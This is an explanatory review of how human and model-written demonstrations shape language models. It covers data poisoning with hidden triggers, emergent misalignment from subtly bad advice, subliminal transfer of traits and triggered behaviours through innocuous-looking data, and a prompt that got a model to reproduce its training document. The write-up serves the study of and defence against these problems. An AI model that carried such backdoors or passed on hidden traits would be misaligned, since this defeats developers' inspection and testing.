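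*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) more directly compares the effects of bad advice and web documents. Fine-tuning four open models on bad advice written by the language model Claude led them to give misaligned answers 17–35% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features linked to misalignment, and many of the documents they found were about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents, tidied up and paired with suitable prompts, produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. When a language model wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, fine-tuning on those produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers, with under 10% incoherent.

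This is limited reassurance about human demonstrators. A web page about a villain differs from an answer to a question, even with a prompt in front of it. Vetter and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the format or the machine-written phrasing made the difference. The missing experiment would have people write plausible but harmful answers to users' questions. A developer also can't assume that its labelers write their own answers, since many of the MTurk workers in 2023 seemed to be using chatbots.

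### What the defences would have caught

In all these experiments the researchers planted or selected the bad data themselves. With no real contributors, they could not test identity checks or limits on how much each person contributes, so the value of those two defences is an inference from the results.

Verifying identity mainly stops one person from posing as many. In the simulation of trolls, combining people's records with checks on single messages cut the error rate to 12%. If each troll had opened a new account for every message, there would have been no records to use, and the error rate would have been around the 19% achieved by checking messages alone. But a saboteur with a genuine passport would pass an identity check, as would a sincere person who gives terrible medical advice. Developers can rarely verify the authors of pretraining text, since most of them never applied to contribute.

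To guard against triggers, a cap on each person's contribution works best as a fixed number of examples rather than a percentage. A cap of 1% would allow 130 examples in a set of 13,000, which is more than the 100 that Wan and colleagues used, and 13,000 examples in a set of 1.3 million. To keep everyone below 100 demonstrations, OpenAI would have needed more than 130 labelers for InstructGPT instead of 40, and would have had less work from each labeler to judge them by. A limit of 100 has also not been shown to be safe, particularly for examples with wrong answers. A percentage makes more sense against bad advice without a trigger. With a cap of 5%, at least five people would have had to work together to reach the 25% that caused trouble with health advice.

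Several reviewers would have caught many of the crude examples. If three reviewers each notice 80% of wrong labels, and each misses labels independently of the others, all three will miss only 0.8%, or about one of the 100 mislabelled examples about James Bond. They would have had no reason to reject the correctly labelled examples. Reviewers would also recognise gibberish, but pretraining data is too large to read in full. At 250 words a minute, one person would need roughly 6,500 working years to read the 260 billion tokens that trained the largest model in the pretraining study. Fine-tuning data is small enough to read in full, and reviewers should have noticed the answers that complied with harmful requests.

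Catching subtly bad advice takes reviewers who know the subject. Vetter and colleagues used advice from which openly harmful answers and those flagged by safety classifiers had already been removed, and it still misaligned every model they tried. An ordinary content filter would probably have let it through too.

Software can also look for examples that the model predicts poorly, much as statistical methods give less weight to poor workers. Wan and colleagues removed the 6.3% of examples that their model predicted worst, which took out half of the poison and cut the errors on texts mentioning Bond to 35.2%, while ordinary accuracy fell by 3%. The filter has to run early in training, because after six passes over the data the model had learned the poison so well that removing half of it would have meant discarding 53% of the training set. Stopping the training after two passes was also a partial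 defence. It cut the errors to 21.4% but lowered accuracy by 4.5%. OpenAI made 16 passes over InstructGPT's demonstrations, which may therefore have made the model more vulnerable to poisoning, though nobody measured this.

Tests of the finished model would have exposed the trolls, because the classifier's error rate on correctly labelled messages rose from 4% to 31%. They would also have exposed emergent misalignment once it was strong enough to affect the answers. Wang and colleagues saw the internal pattern grow stronger when only 5% of the data was bad, even though their test questions still showed no misbehaviour, so checking activations could give an earlier warning. Ordinary tests would have missed the triggers, because the poisoned models behaved normally without them and a tester who doesn't know the trigger phrase is unlikely to type it by chance.

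A developer should keep a record of who contributed each example. If someone later discovers a trigger, the developer can use the record to find the same contributor's other work, inspect it, remove it and repeat the fine-tuning.

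## Do the demonstrators' backgrounds show in the model?

Honest, careful demonstrators can answer the same question differently because of their backgrounds. A retired nurse in Ohio and a young graduate in Manila might comfort a grieving user in different words without either making a mistake. The user will notice such a difference only if groups differ in what they write or prefer, training preserves the difference, and it appears in the finished model's answers.

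The mixture formula gives a rough idea of the sizes involved. Suppose the members of one group offer a bereaved user a religious thought in a fraction q₁ of their answers, and everyone else does so in a fraction q₂. If the group's share of the weight rises from s to s′, an ideal imitator's rate changes by

(s′ − s) × (q₁ − q₂)

If the group offers a religious thought 70% of the time and everyone else does so 45% of the time, raising the group's share of the team from 10% to 30% moves the imitator's rate from 47.5% to 52.5% at a sampling temperature of 1, which is a small change. At a temperature near zero, the imitator goes from never offering a religious thought to always offering one, because offering one has become the more common response. If everyone else's rate were 55%, the same change in the group's share would make no difference at a temperature near zero.

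Researchers have hardly tested whether demonstrators' backgrounds show in a model that imitates them. They have mostly studied people who rated or compared text, not people who wrote answers for a model to imitate.

### Differences between groups

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 crowd workers in the United States to rate 15 short posts: five that were anti-Black, five in African American English, and five that contained swear words. The workers also filled in questionnaires about their beliefs. The table shows how closely several of the workers' characteristics were associated with how offensive they rated the anti-Black posts. The figures for gender and race are differences between averages, in units of the ratings' spread (d), and the others are correlations (r). The last column converts d to r and gives the square of r for each characteristic.

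| Characteristic of the rater | Association | Share of variation between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | r = 0.45 | 20% |
| Support for free offensive speech | r = −0.39 | 16% |
| Conservative politics | r = −0.37 | 14% |
| Gender | d = 0.32 | 2–3% |
| Race (Black or white) | d = 0.30 | 1% |

The shares overlap, so they can't be added up. Race would still explain only about 2% if the sample had contained equal numbers of Black and white people, instead of being 13% Black and 85% white.

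Beliefs predicted the ratings far better than race or gender did, but the comparison is a little unfair. The questionnaire on racist beliefs measured denial of racial inequality, and one of the posts played down anti-Black racism. Someone who agrees with such a post is unlikely to find it offensive, so the correlation is high partly because the questionnaire and the rating asked people nearly the same thing.

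The kind of text also matters. Black and white workers gave the posts in African American English similar offensiveness ratings, and workers' racist beliefs explained less than 1% of the variation in their ratings of how racist those posts were. A developer can't assume that a group that differs from others on one subject will also differ on another.

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person scored five chatbot responses on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The chatbot had no safety training, and all the prompts related to gender.

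The paper's summary reports that men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, but the 18% refers to odds. If a woman had a 50% chance of calling a response toxic, a similar man would have about a 45% chance. Black participants' ratings of emotional awareness were 44% higher than white participants', also in terms of odds, which would turn a 50% chance into 59%. For conservatives compared with liberals, a 50% chance would become 56%.

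Most of the other differences were too small to detect. The regressions compared 14 categories of people with a reference group on each of the five qualities, and only seven of the 70 comparisons were statistically significant. All seven had p-values of 0.01 or less, so chance probably doesn't explain them. None was between Americans and Germans.

People within each group also disagreed a lot. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Someone's group therefore only weakly predicts how that person will rate a response.

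*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, reports a much larger survey in which nationality was not a reliable guide to values. The sample was 15,000 people, nationally representative of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose a favourite among four responses to each. The researchers had selected three of the responses to represent the two ends and the middle of a range of values, such as from traditional and religious to secular. In every country, people's average scores centred on the middle, with substantial numbers of people on either side. Adding one Italian and one Brazilian labeler to a team would therefore add two people's views, which may not be typical of their countries.

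Public datasets now let other researchers look for such differences. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* links ratings from 1,500 people to their detailed profiles, and its creators gave the participants no guidelines on what makes a good response. But only one person judged the responses to each prompt, so an apparent difference between groups could come from the prompts. Zhang, Milli and colleagues released the Community Alignment dataset, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare groups on the same material.

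### What survives training

Ali and colleagues also trained separate models on different groups' ratings, using direct preference optimisation. This method turns ratings into pairs of better and worse responses and trains the model to make the better ones more probable, without a separate reward model. They repeated each comparison with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, using equal numbers of ratings from both groups. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and classified each answer as emotionally aware or not.

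| Groups whose ratings trained the models | Average gap between the models | Effect of training on everyone's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 0.035 less toxic | 0.242 less toxic |
| Liberals compared with conservatives | 0.049 more emotionally aware | 0.083 more emotionally aware |
| White compared with Black people | 0.046 more emotionally aware | 0.083 more emotionally aware |

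The gap between models trained on women's ratings and models trained on men's is about a seventh of the training's overall effect. For emotional awareness, the gaps are more than half of the overall effect, so a developer who cares about that quality has reason to care who supplies the ratings.

This experiment controls for most explanations of the gaps other than background. Both groups in each comparison came through the same recruitment platform, read the same definitions and rated responses from the same pool, and their ratings were used to train copies of the same models. It is still unclear how much of each gap would appear between any two sets of people. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and a different 138 Black participants might have produced a somewhat different model. Repeating the training on seven models doesn't reduce this uncertainty,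 because all seven learned from the same people. Training separate copies of a model on two random halves of one group would show how large a gap can arise by chance.

The scoring is also a problem, because GPT-4o-mini judged how emotionally aware the responses were. If its standards resemble those of white liberals, models trained on white liberals' ratings will score higher without serving anyone else better. Two human experts checked 50 responses, and their judgements matched the automatic scores 85% of the time, but two experts can't show whether people from other groups would have agreed.

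The contrasts were also extreme, since each model learned from only one group. If the effect grows in proportion to a group's share, moving a team from 50% to 60% women would lower the toxicity score by about 0.0035. The method of handling disagreement between raters had a larger effect. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, while training on the majority's rating for each response reduced it by 0.158. Part of that difference may come from the amount of data, because a majority vote leaves one label per response instead of about three.

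Training can also fail almost entirely to pick up a group's preferences. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used a GPT-4o judge to simulate a labeler who always preferred, for example, the most traditional of the available responses, then trained two Llama models on its choices. When the responses were independent samples from ordinary models, the fine-tuned models expressed the preferred values hardly more than the originals did, even when the samples came from 21 different models. When the researchers instead asked one model to write four responses with diverse values, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about 70–90% of the time.

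The labeler's preferences were equally strong in both cases, but the ordinary responses gave it little variety to choose from. On the everyday prompts from the survey, sets of four independent samples contained at least one traditional response only 15% of the time, compared with 60% for the deliberately varied sets. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses had the same problem as the other training methods, because its examples also came from the models' own responses.

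People who write their own demonstrations don't have this limit. A labeler who thinks a grieving user needs a prayer can write one, even if no model would have suggested it. Backgrounds may therefore show more in demonstrations than in preference comparisons, though none of these experiments compared the two.

### What users meet

Zhang, Milli and colleagues gave the survey's prompts to 21 open and commercial models to find out what values they express. In English, all 21 models' answers leaned towards secular values and towards individual autonomy over economic and physical security. Only 41% of people's scores fell in the region that the models covered.

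The 41% is less certain than the direction of the lean, because two problems could affect the figure but neither would push all 21 models to the same side. First, each person's score on a dimension came from about seven choices, since 70% of the 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions. People who chose at random among the three selected responses would have had scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models answered every prompt, so their scores had less random spread. Second, the main analysis excluded choices of the fourth response, a default answer from a Llama model, which may have removed some evidence that people liked what models already write.

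The survey can't show that labelers caused the lean. Models from developers who hired different people lean the same way, which suggests a shared cause, such as similar pretraining text or similar ideas of how an assistant should behave. The lean was also weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and security-minded answers. That fits the mixture formula, because a Hindi prompt gives more weight to people who write in Hindi, most of whom would come from the pretraining text. But a developer may also have hired Hindi-speaking labelers, so this isn't conclusive.

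A model's agreement with a group is generally poor evidence that the group trained it. Sap and colleagues compared the scores of Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, with the ratings of 173 people. On anti-Black posts, the detector's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Even a clear difference would not show whether people with racist beliefs had labelled the detector's training data or the detector had missed prejudice that contained no obvious insults.

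### The dispute over "delve"

ChatGPT became known for using words such as "delve" and "intricate" far more than people do. Some commentators suggested that this came from labelers in Africa, where these words might be more common in English. If that were right, it would be an unusually visible effect of labelers' backgrounds on what users read.

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), the linguist Tom Juzek and the philosopher Zina Ward consider other possible explanations: the training algorithm, the model's associations with scientific writing, human feedback and settings such as the sampling temperature. They later ran an experiment on human feedback.

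Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, first compared two versions of a small Llama model, one that had only been pretrained and one that Meta had trained further. Both continued nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020. The later version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the earlier one. It used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier version did, and all but one of those more often than the human authors had. So the overuse in this model arose mainly after pretraining, although the comparison can't separate the effect of preference training from the effects of whatever else Meta did at that stage.

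Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa. The participants chose between pairs of machine-written abstracts that were similar in length and content, but one had many of the overused words and the other had few. Juzek and Ward excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 choices. The remaining participants chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

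This is weaker evidence than it seems. The main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but its z-score of 33 comes from testing whether the rate differs from zero, rather than from 50%. That score implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which would not usually count as significant.

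The experiment also couldn't test the claim about regional English. Every participant came from the Global South, so there was no comparison group, and Juzek and Ward had removed abstracts containing "delve" and other notorious words because people have become suspicious of them. They point out that labelers also tend to be young, and that almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots existed. People skimming an unfamiliar text might take an impressive word as a sign of quality, wherever they live.

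A better test would show the same pairs of abstracts to people from Africa, Britain and the United States who were alike in age and education. If one group chose the wordier abstracts 52.4% of the time and another 50%, the test would need about 6,800 choices from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if each person made several choices.

If labelers slightly prefer such words, reinforcement learning can turn that preference into a strong habit. The usual method includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities. A preference of 52.4% to 47.6% corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.524/0.476), or 0.096. That difference multiplies the ratio of preferred to other answers by 2.6 when β = 0.1,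 and by about 120 when β = 0.02.

An ideal imitator sampled at a temperature of 1 uses a word only as often as its demonstrators did. A large rise in a word's use is therefore more likely to come from training on preference comparisons than from imitation, unless the demonstrators already used the word that often.

### Who is missing from a team of 40

Even where backgrounds matter, a small team may have nobody from a given group. Suppose a group makes up 2% of users and a developer draws 40 labelers at random from all users. The chance that none of them belongs to the group is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, and the chance that exactly one does is about 36%. The developer would need 149 labelers for a 95% chance of including at least one member. If there were ten separate groups of this size, a team of 40 would have less than a 1% chance of including someone from all ten.

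Real teams aren't random samples of users, and the nationalities in InstructGPT's small survey suggest as much. A vendor can make up for a missing group by deliberately recruiting from it, but one recruit can't represent everyone in the group. If 70% of the group hold some view, a single recruit picked from it at random has a 30% chance of not holding that view.

Hiring someone also gives them little influence on ordinary prompts. When a prompt gives no hint of who is answering, one of 40 equally productive demonstrators gets 2.5% of the weight in the imitator's predictions, and at a low temperature the imitator would hardly ever answer as that person does. A developer who wants a small group's knowledge to reach users should therefore give its members the prompts about their own language, customs or history, just as it would give medical questions to physicians. Whether fairness requires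 including the group on the team is a separate question.

### Background and instructions

A labeler's work can reflect the developer's guidelines as well as the labeler's own views. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways of collecting data for language models. A developer can prescribe a view in detailed guidelines and treat disagreement as error, or leave terms such as "helpful" undefined and invite people to apply their own understanding. The distinction applies to both demonstrations and comparisons.

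Google took the first approach with its chatbot LaMDA and based its definition of safety on its own AI principles. OpenAI also took this approach with WebGPT, a model that searched the web to answer questions, and gave its contractors a video and detailed instructions. Anthropic mostly let its crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

Background should matter less under detailed guidelines, because labelers have less room for their own views. Most of the evidence on background comes from studies where people were largely free to apply their own views. Sap and colleagues asked for readers' own perceptions, and the participants in PRISM and Community Alignment chose what they preferred. The differences in these studies are therefore probably larger than a developer with detailed guidelines would see. But guidelines don't remove the differences entirely. Kirk and colleagues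 note that some disagreement remains even after detailed instructions and training tasks. Sap and colleagues point out that some datasets still showed bias against African American English even though their labelers had followed detailed definitions of toxicity.

These studies differ in which causes they can tell apart.

| Study | Groups under the same instructions? | Separate models trained for each group? | What it can isolate |
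|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues | Yes | No | Associations between raters' beliefs or identities and their ratings |
| Ali and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Effect of groups' ratings on a model, apart from instructions, vendor and pretraining |
| Zhang, Milli and colleagues' survey | Yes, in translation | No | Differences between people's preferences and models' answers, but not the cause |
| Juzek and Ward | Only one broad region | No | Preference for certain words, but not the effect of region |

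Only the experiment by Ali and colleagues follows a difference between groups into trained models while holding the rest of the process constant, and it used ratings. To test demonstrations the same way, researchers would recruit two groups through one vendor and give everyone the same prompts. Half of each group would follow a detailed handbook, and the other half would answer as they thought best. Fine-tuning a copy of the same model on each of the four sets of answers would show how much background and the handbook each matter, and whether the handbook makes the groups' models more alike. Two more models, trained on random halves of one set, would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

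## Who is imitated when other models write the demonstrations?

Many of the answers used to train chatbots come from other chatbots. *Grove MoE* (2025), a technical report on an open model, attributes this to the scarcity and cost of human writing. Its developers began with one to two million examples from human annotators and open sources. They then had language models write new prompts, collected candidate answers from models made by Alibaba, Google and OpenAI, and used a model to grade the results. This way, a developer pays fewer people to write but still has to decide which models to copy, and people helped train those models.

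### How much of the data models write

Open datasets show most clearly who wrote the demonstrations. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) itemises part of the Tülu 3 mixture, an open fine-tuning set of 939,344 examples. Hired writers wrote the 9,500 answers from No Robots, and volunteers supplied the 7,132 examples from OpenAssistant, which together make up 1.8% of the mixture. Another 9.6% comes from FLAN v2, which recasts older research datasets as instructions. But about 70% is listed only as additional synthetic and curated data, so people may have written far more than 1.8%.

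The leading commercial laboratories disclose less. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* explains that developers must now tell Californians whether they used synthetic data, which is data generated by AI. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* confirms that the company uses both synthetic data and material from human trainers. The business news site PYMNTS compared OpenAI's filing with Anthropic's and found that both relied on general categories and named no datasets. Outsiders cannot tell from either filing what share of the demonstrations people wrote.

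In a notice about training, Anthropic describes fine-tuning on "examples of appropriate outputs", which could come from people or from models. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* announces a document describing the values and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, and says that Claude uses this document to write synthetic training data, including responses. Models therefore write some of Claude's demonstrations, but Anthropic has not made clear what proportion.

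### Growing a dataset from 175 examples

The first well-known recipe needed very little human writing. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, started from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with an instruction and a worked answer. They used GPT-3, before any training to follow instructions, to produce the rest:

1. A program shows GPT-3 eight instructions, six by people and two that GPT-3 wrote earlier, and GPT-3 adds new ones.
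2. GPT-3 sorts each new instruction by whether it asks for a classification, such as labelling a review positive or negative.
3. GPT-3 writes an input and an answer. For classifications it writes the label first and then an input to fit, because otherwise it tends to produce inputs that all deserve the same label.
4. The program discards instructions that closely resemble existing ones or mention things like images, and adds the rest to the pool.

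In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 wrote 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 58% had an acceptable answer and 54% had no faults at all. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this flawed material still raised its score for word overlap with reference answers on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop when it should, so much of the gain probably came from learning the format, which fits the argument in LIMA.

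The 175 tasks had a lot of influence for such a small set. Each one appeared in about 3.4% of the prompts for new instructions, and someone who wrote ten of them would have had at least one in about 30% of those prompts. According to the mixture formula, the examples in a prompt also shift GPT-3's predictions towards those of people in its pretraining text who write similarly, so the few people who wrote the seed tasks partly determine which other writers it imitates.

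### One answer under Constitutional AI

Self-Instruct gives a developer little control over what the answers are like. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to control one aspect, harmfulness, without paying people to label harmful outputs. In *Constitutional AI*, they had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to written principles. The table shows this process for their example, a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.

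| Stage | What happens to the answer | Where human choices enter |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Someone asks for help getting into the network | Crowd workers wrote 42,496 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and a model added 140,335 in the same vein |
| First answer | The model recommends an app for the job | Researchers trained this model on crowd workers' comparisons about helpfulness, and left out those about harm |
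| Critique | The model writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal | Researchers wrote 16 principles, from which a program draws one at random, and sample critiques to show the format |
| Revision | The model advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble | Researchers worded the request to rewrite and chose to produce four revisions per prompt |
| Fine-tuning | A pretrained model learns to give the revised answer to the original request | Researchers kept the revisions from every round and mixed in ordinary helpful answers |
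| Reinforcement learning | A model compares pairs of new answers and picks the less harmful one | Researchers wrote 16 principles for comparing answers, and crowd workers supplied 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness |

The fine-tuning set would hold about a million demonstrations, with four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts and two helpful answers for each of 135,296 other prompts. People wrote none of the answers. The finished demonstration leaves out the first answer and the critique, so it looks as if its writer had simply refused to help with hacking.

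Crowd workers judged the final model less harmful than one trained on human comparisons about harm. Those comparisons had probably rewarded evasive replies, because workers were told only to choose the more harmless one. For the new evaluation, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer answers that engaged with the question. Some of the final model's advantage may therefore come from better instructions, which the researchers could also have given to the people supplying the training data.

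The principles seem to have guided the model only loosely. Using more of them did not noticeably change the harmlessness scores, and the largest models did almost as well when they rewrote their responses without a critique. The critiques themselves were often inaccurate or overstated. This suggests that much of the harmlessness came from the model's existing idea of harm, which it had learned from pretraining and the crowd workers' feedback. The wording still mattered in places. When overtrained models began to scold users or tell them "you are valid, valued, and cared for", the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction.

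### Copying a larger model

Both of these methods train a model on answers from a model much like itself. Distillation instead trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger and more expensive to run. In the simplest version, a developer collects prompts, samples the teacher's answers, discards the bad ones and fine-tunes the student on the rest. This is behavioural cloning with the teacher as the only demonstrator. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) describes an early example, Alpaca, which took its prompts from Self-Instruct's method and its answers from text-davinci-003, a later InstructGPT model. Alpaca therefore imitated a model that OpenAI's labelers had helped to train.

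A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities has a richer source than its written answers. If the teacher would begin an answer one way 60% of the time and another way 40% of the time, one sample reveals only one of the two, while the probabilities reveal both. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text itself, and training minimises

L = E_h[ D(π_S(·|h) ‖ π_T(·|h)) ]

Here D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, π_S and π_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token, and the history h includes what the student has written. The student learns how the teacher would continue from situations the student gets into. The teacher never writes demonstrations, so a developer using this method has none to inspect.

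### Traits with no visible trace

Even when the teacher does write demonstrations, reading them may not help. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported what they called subliminal learning, in which a student takes on a teacher's trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the user's message, tells the teacher that it loves cats.
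2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A fresh copy of the same model learns from the remaining answers by supervised fine-tuning, without seeing the instruction about cats.
5. Researchers ask this student what its favourite animal is.

The student outputs "cat" more often than before training. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and it also appeared when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers. In one of Nief and colleagues' own experiments, training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves raised the share of answers mentioning wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%.

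Cloud and colleagues' theory explains why a shared starting model would matter. In simplified form, suppose that teacher and student began with identical weights and that further training changed the teacher's by a small amount Δ. On any input, their outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each weight affects the output. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by a multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this move and the teacher's change is proportional to

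Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

So the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If the student started with different weights, its J would differ and the argument would no longer hold.

The cat-loving teacher has a prompt rather than altered weights, but the effect is similar. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, comparable to the "high skill" direction in Karvonen's chess model. The student learned to add a similar vector, and undoing that change removed more than half of the trait. When an animal's vector did not change the original model's stated preferences, as with giraffes and frogs, the preference for that animal did not transfer to the student.

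### Replications and limits

The effect is real but fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the original weights without changing them. The effect was strongest when this addition was of medium size, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In the wolf experiment, removing the standard prompt at test time cut the rate from 50.4% to 12.9%. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

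Four months later, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also tested whether teacher and student must start as the same model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued that they must, and Cloud and colleagues had found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. Tang and colleagues compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and the typical size of the gain in those cases.

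| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared start is therefore not necessary, at least in small models, but it makes a very large difference. The last column leaves out failed runs, so the average effect between different models is even smaller than the column shows. The strongest transfer between Pythia models often came after so much training that the student's general language ability had declined.

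Numbers may also be unusually poor at carrying traits between different models. Tang and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose, after filtering. In their own on-policy experiments, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, some of which involved larger models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned skills and hidden behaviours set off by a trigger can also transfer, although the students always fell short of their teachers.

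### What inspection can miss

A reviewer who read all the number lists would find nothing about cats. Developers' checks for careless or malicious contributors would not help either, because they measure the quality of the text. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, starts with training on bad advice that a specialist could recognise.

Developers who train on a model's answers need to record which model wrote them, its version and its system prompt. Testing the teacher model is also useful but may not be enough. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar measured preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how their training documents had expressed the preference.

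The risk is greatest when a company trains a model on answers written by a closely related model. Constitutional AI probably did this, because the model that wrote the revisions and the model that learned from them both came from Anthropic's own pretrained models. The effect was first described three years later, so Bai and colleagues could hardly have tested for it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier one. That rules out inherited weights, but a new model can still learn from an older one's answers. Human demonstrators share no weights with the student, so their writing should not carry this signal, though it may pass on other habits.

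### Who makes the choice now

The people who write behaviour documents now have some of the power to choose demonstrators. In 2022 they were a few Anthropic researchers, who chose 16 principles "in an ad hoc manner" and thought a larger group should eventually redo them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is far longer, at more than 35,000 tokens, and covers the company's main public models but not all of its specialised ones. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave.

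These documents were not always public. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long account of its values in late 2025, before Anthropic had published one. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training.

A behaviour document replaces only the labelers' handbook. A model still has to write the answers, and it interprets the document in light of its earlier training. Under one principle from 2022, the preferred response is the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers relied on the model's idea of such a person rather than consulting one. The model had formed that idea from pretraining text and whatever human feedback it had received.

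Engineers who choose a teacher model make a similar decision, perhaps without realizing it. If they pick the teacher with the best mathematics scores, the student may also learn that teacher's tone, refusal habits and opinions. Grove MoE learned from a blend of answers from three companies' models, and each company had made its own decisions about labelers and guidelines.

When a model writes the demonstrations, an imitator can learn quite directly from the work of the people who trained that model. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) extracted about 930,000 examples from a fine-tuned model and used them to fine-tune OLMo 2 7B. The resulting model performed comparably to one trained on the original fine-tuning data on all but one test. People who wrote for the original dataset may have influenced the second model without knowing it existed.

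### Whether human demonstrators still matter

The case that human demonstrations no longer matter rests mainly on cost. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal budgets. Synthetic data gave high win rates for as little as $200–400, while human data needed roughly a hundred times the budget to catch up on helpfulness and never caught up on summarising. The gap may well be larger for demonstrations, since writing an answer takes a person longer than choosing between two. Self-Instruct came close to an early InstructGPT model with only 175 human-written tasks, so developers would have little reason to pay for another 13,000 short answers like those InstructGPT's labelers wrote.

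A model that writes demonstrations cheaply and well can usually do so because people trained it. Self-Instruct used a version of GPT-3 that had not been trained on labelers' work, and almost half of the examples it wrote were faulty. Constitutional AI began with a model trained on crowd workers' comparisons, and Alpaca imitated a model trained on data from OpenAI's labelers. Removing the last group of demonstrators leaves the influence of earlier ones in place but makes it harder to trace and correct, because a mistake that a labeler made in 2022 could pass through several models before anyone notices it.

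Developers also still pay people for work that models do badly, as the $150 an hour paid to former investment bankers suggests. These workers can affect the answers without writing them. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked list from Surge AI, a data vendor, of sites its workers could and could not use when helping to train Claude. Anthropic said it had not known about the list, which Surge AI had reportedly drawn up on its own.

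## Would imitating wise or good people make an AI safe?

Some AI safety researchers hope that imitating decent people could make a powerful AI system safe. If the system did only what a decent person would do, it might behave well even in situations its developers never considered. Choosing the right people to imitate also sounds easier than writing down everything people value.

### What a perfect imitator would try to do

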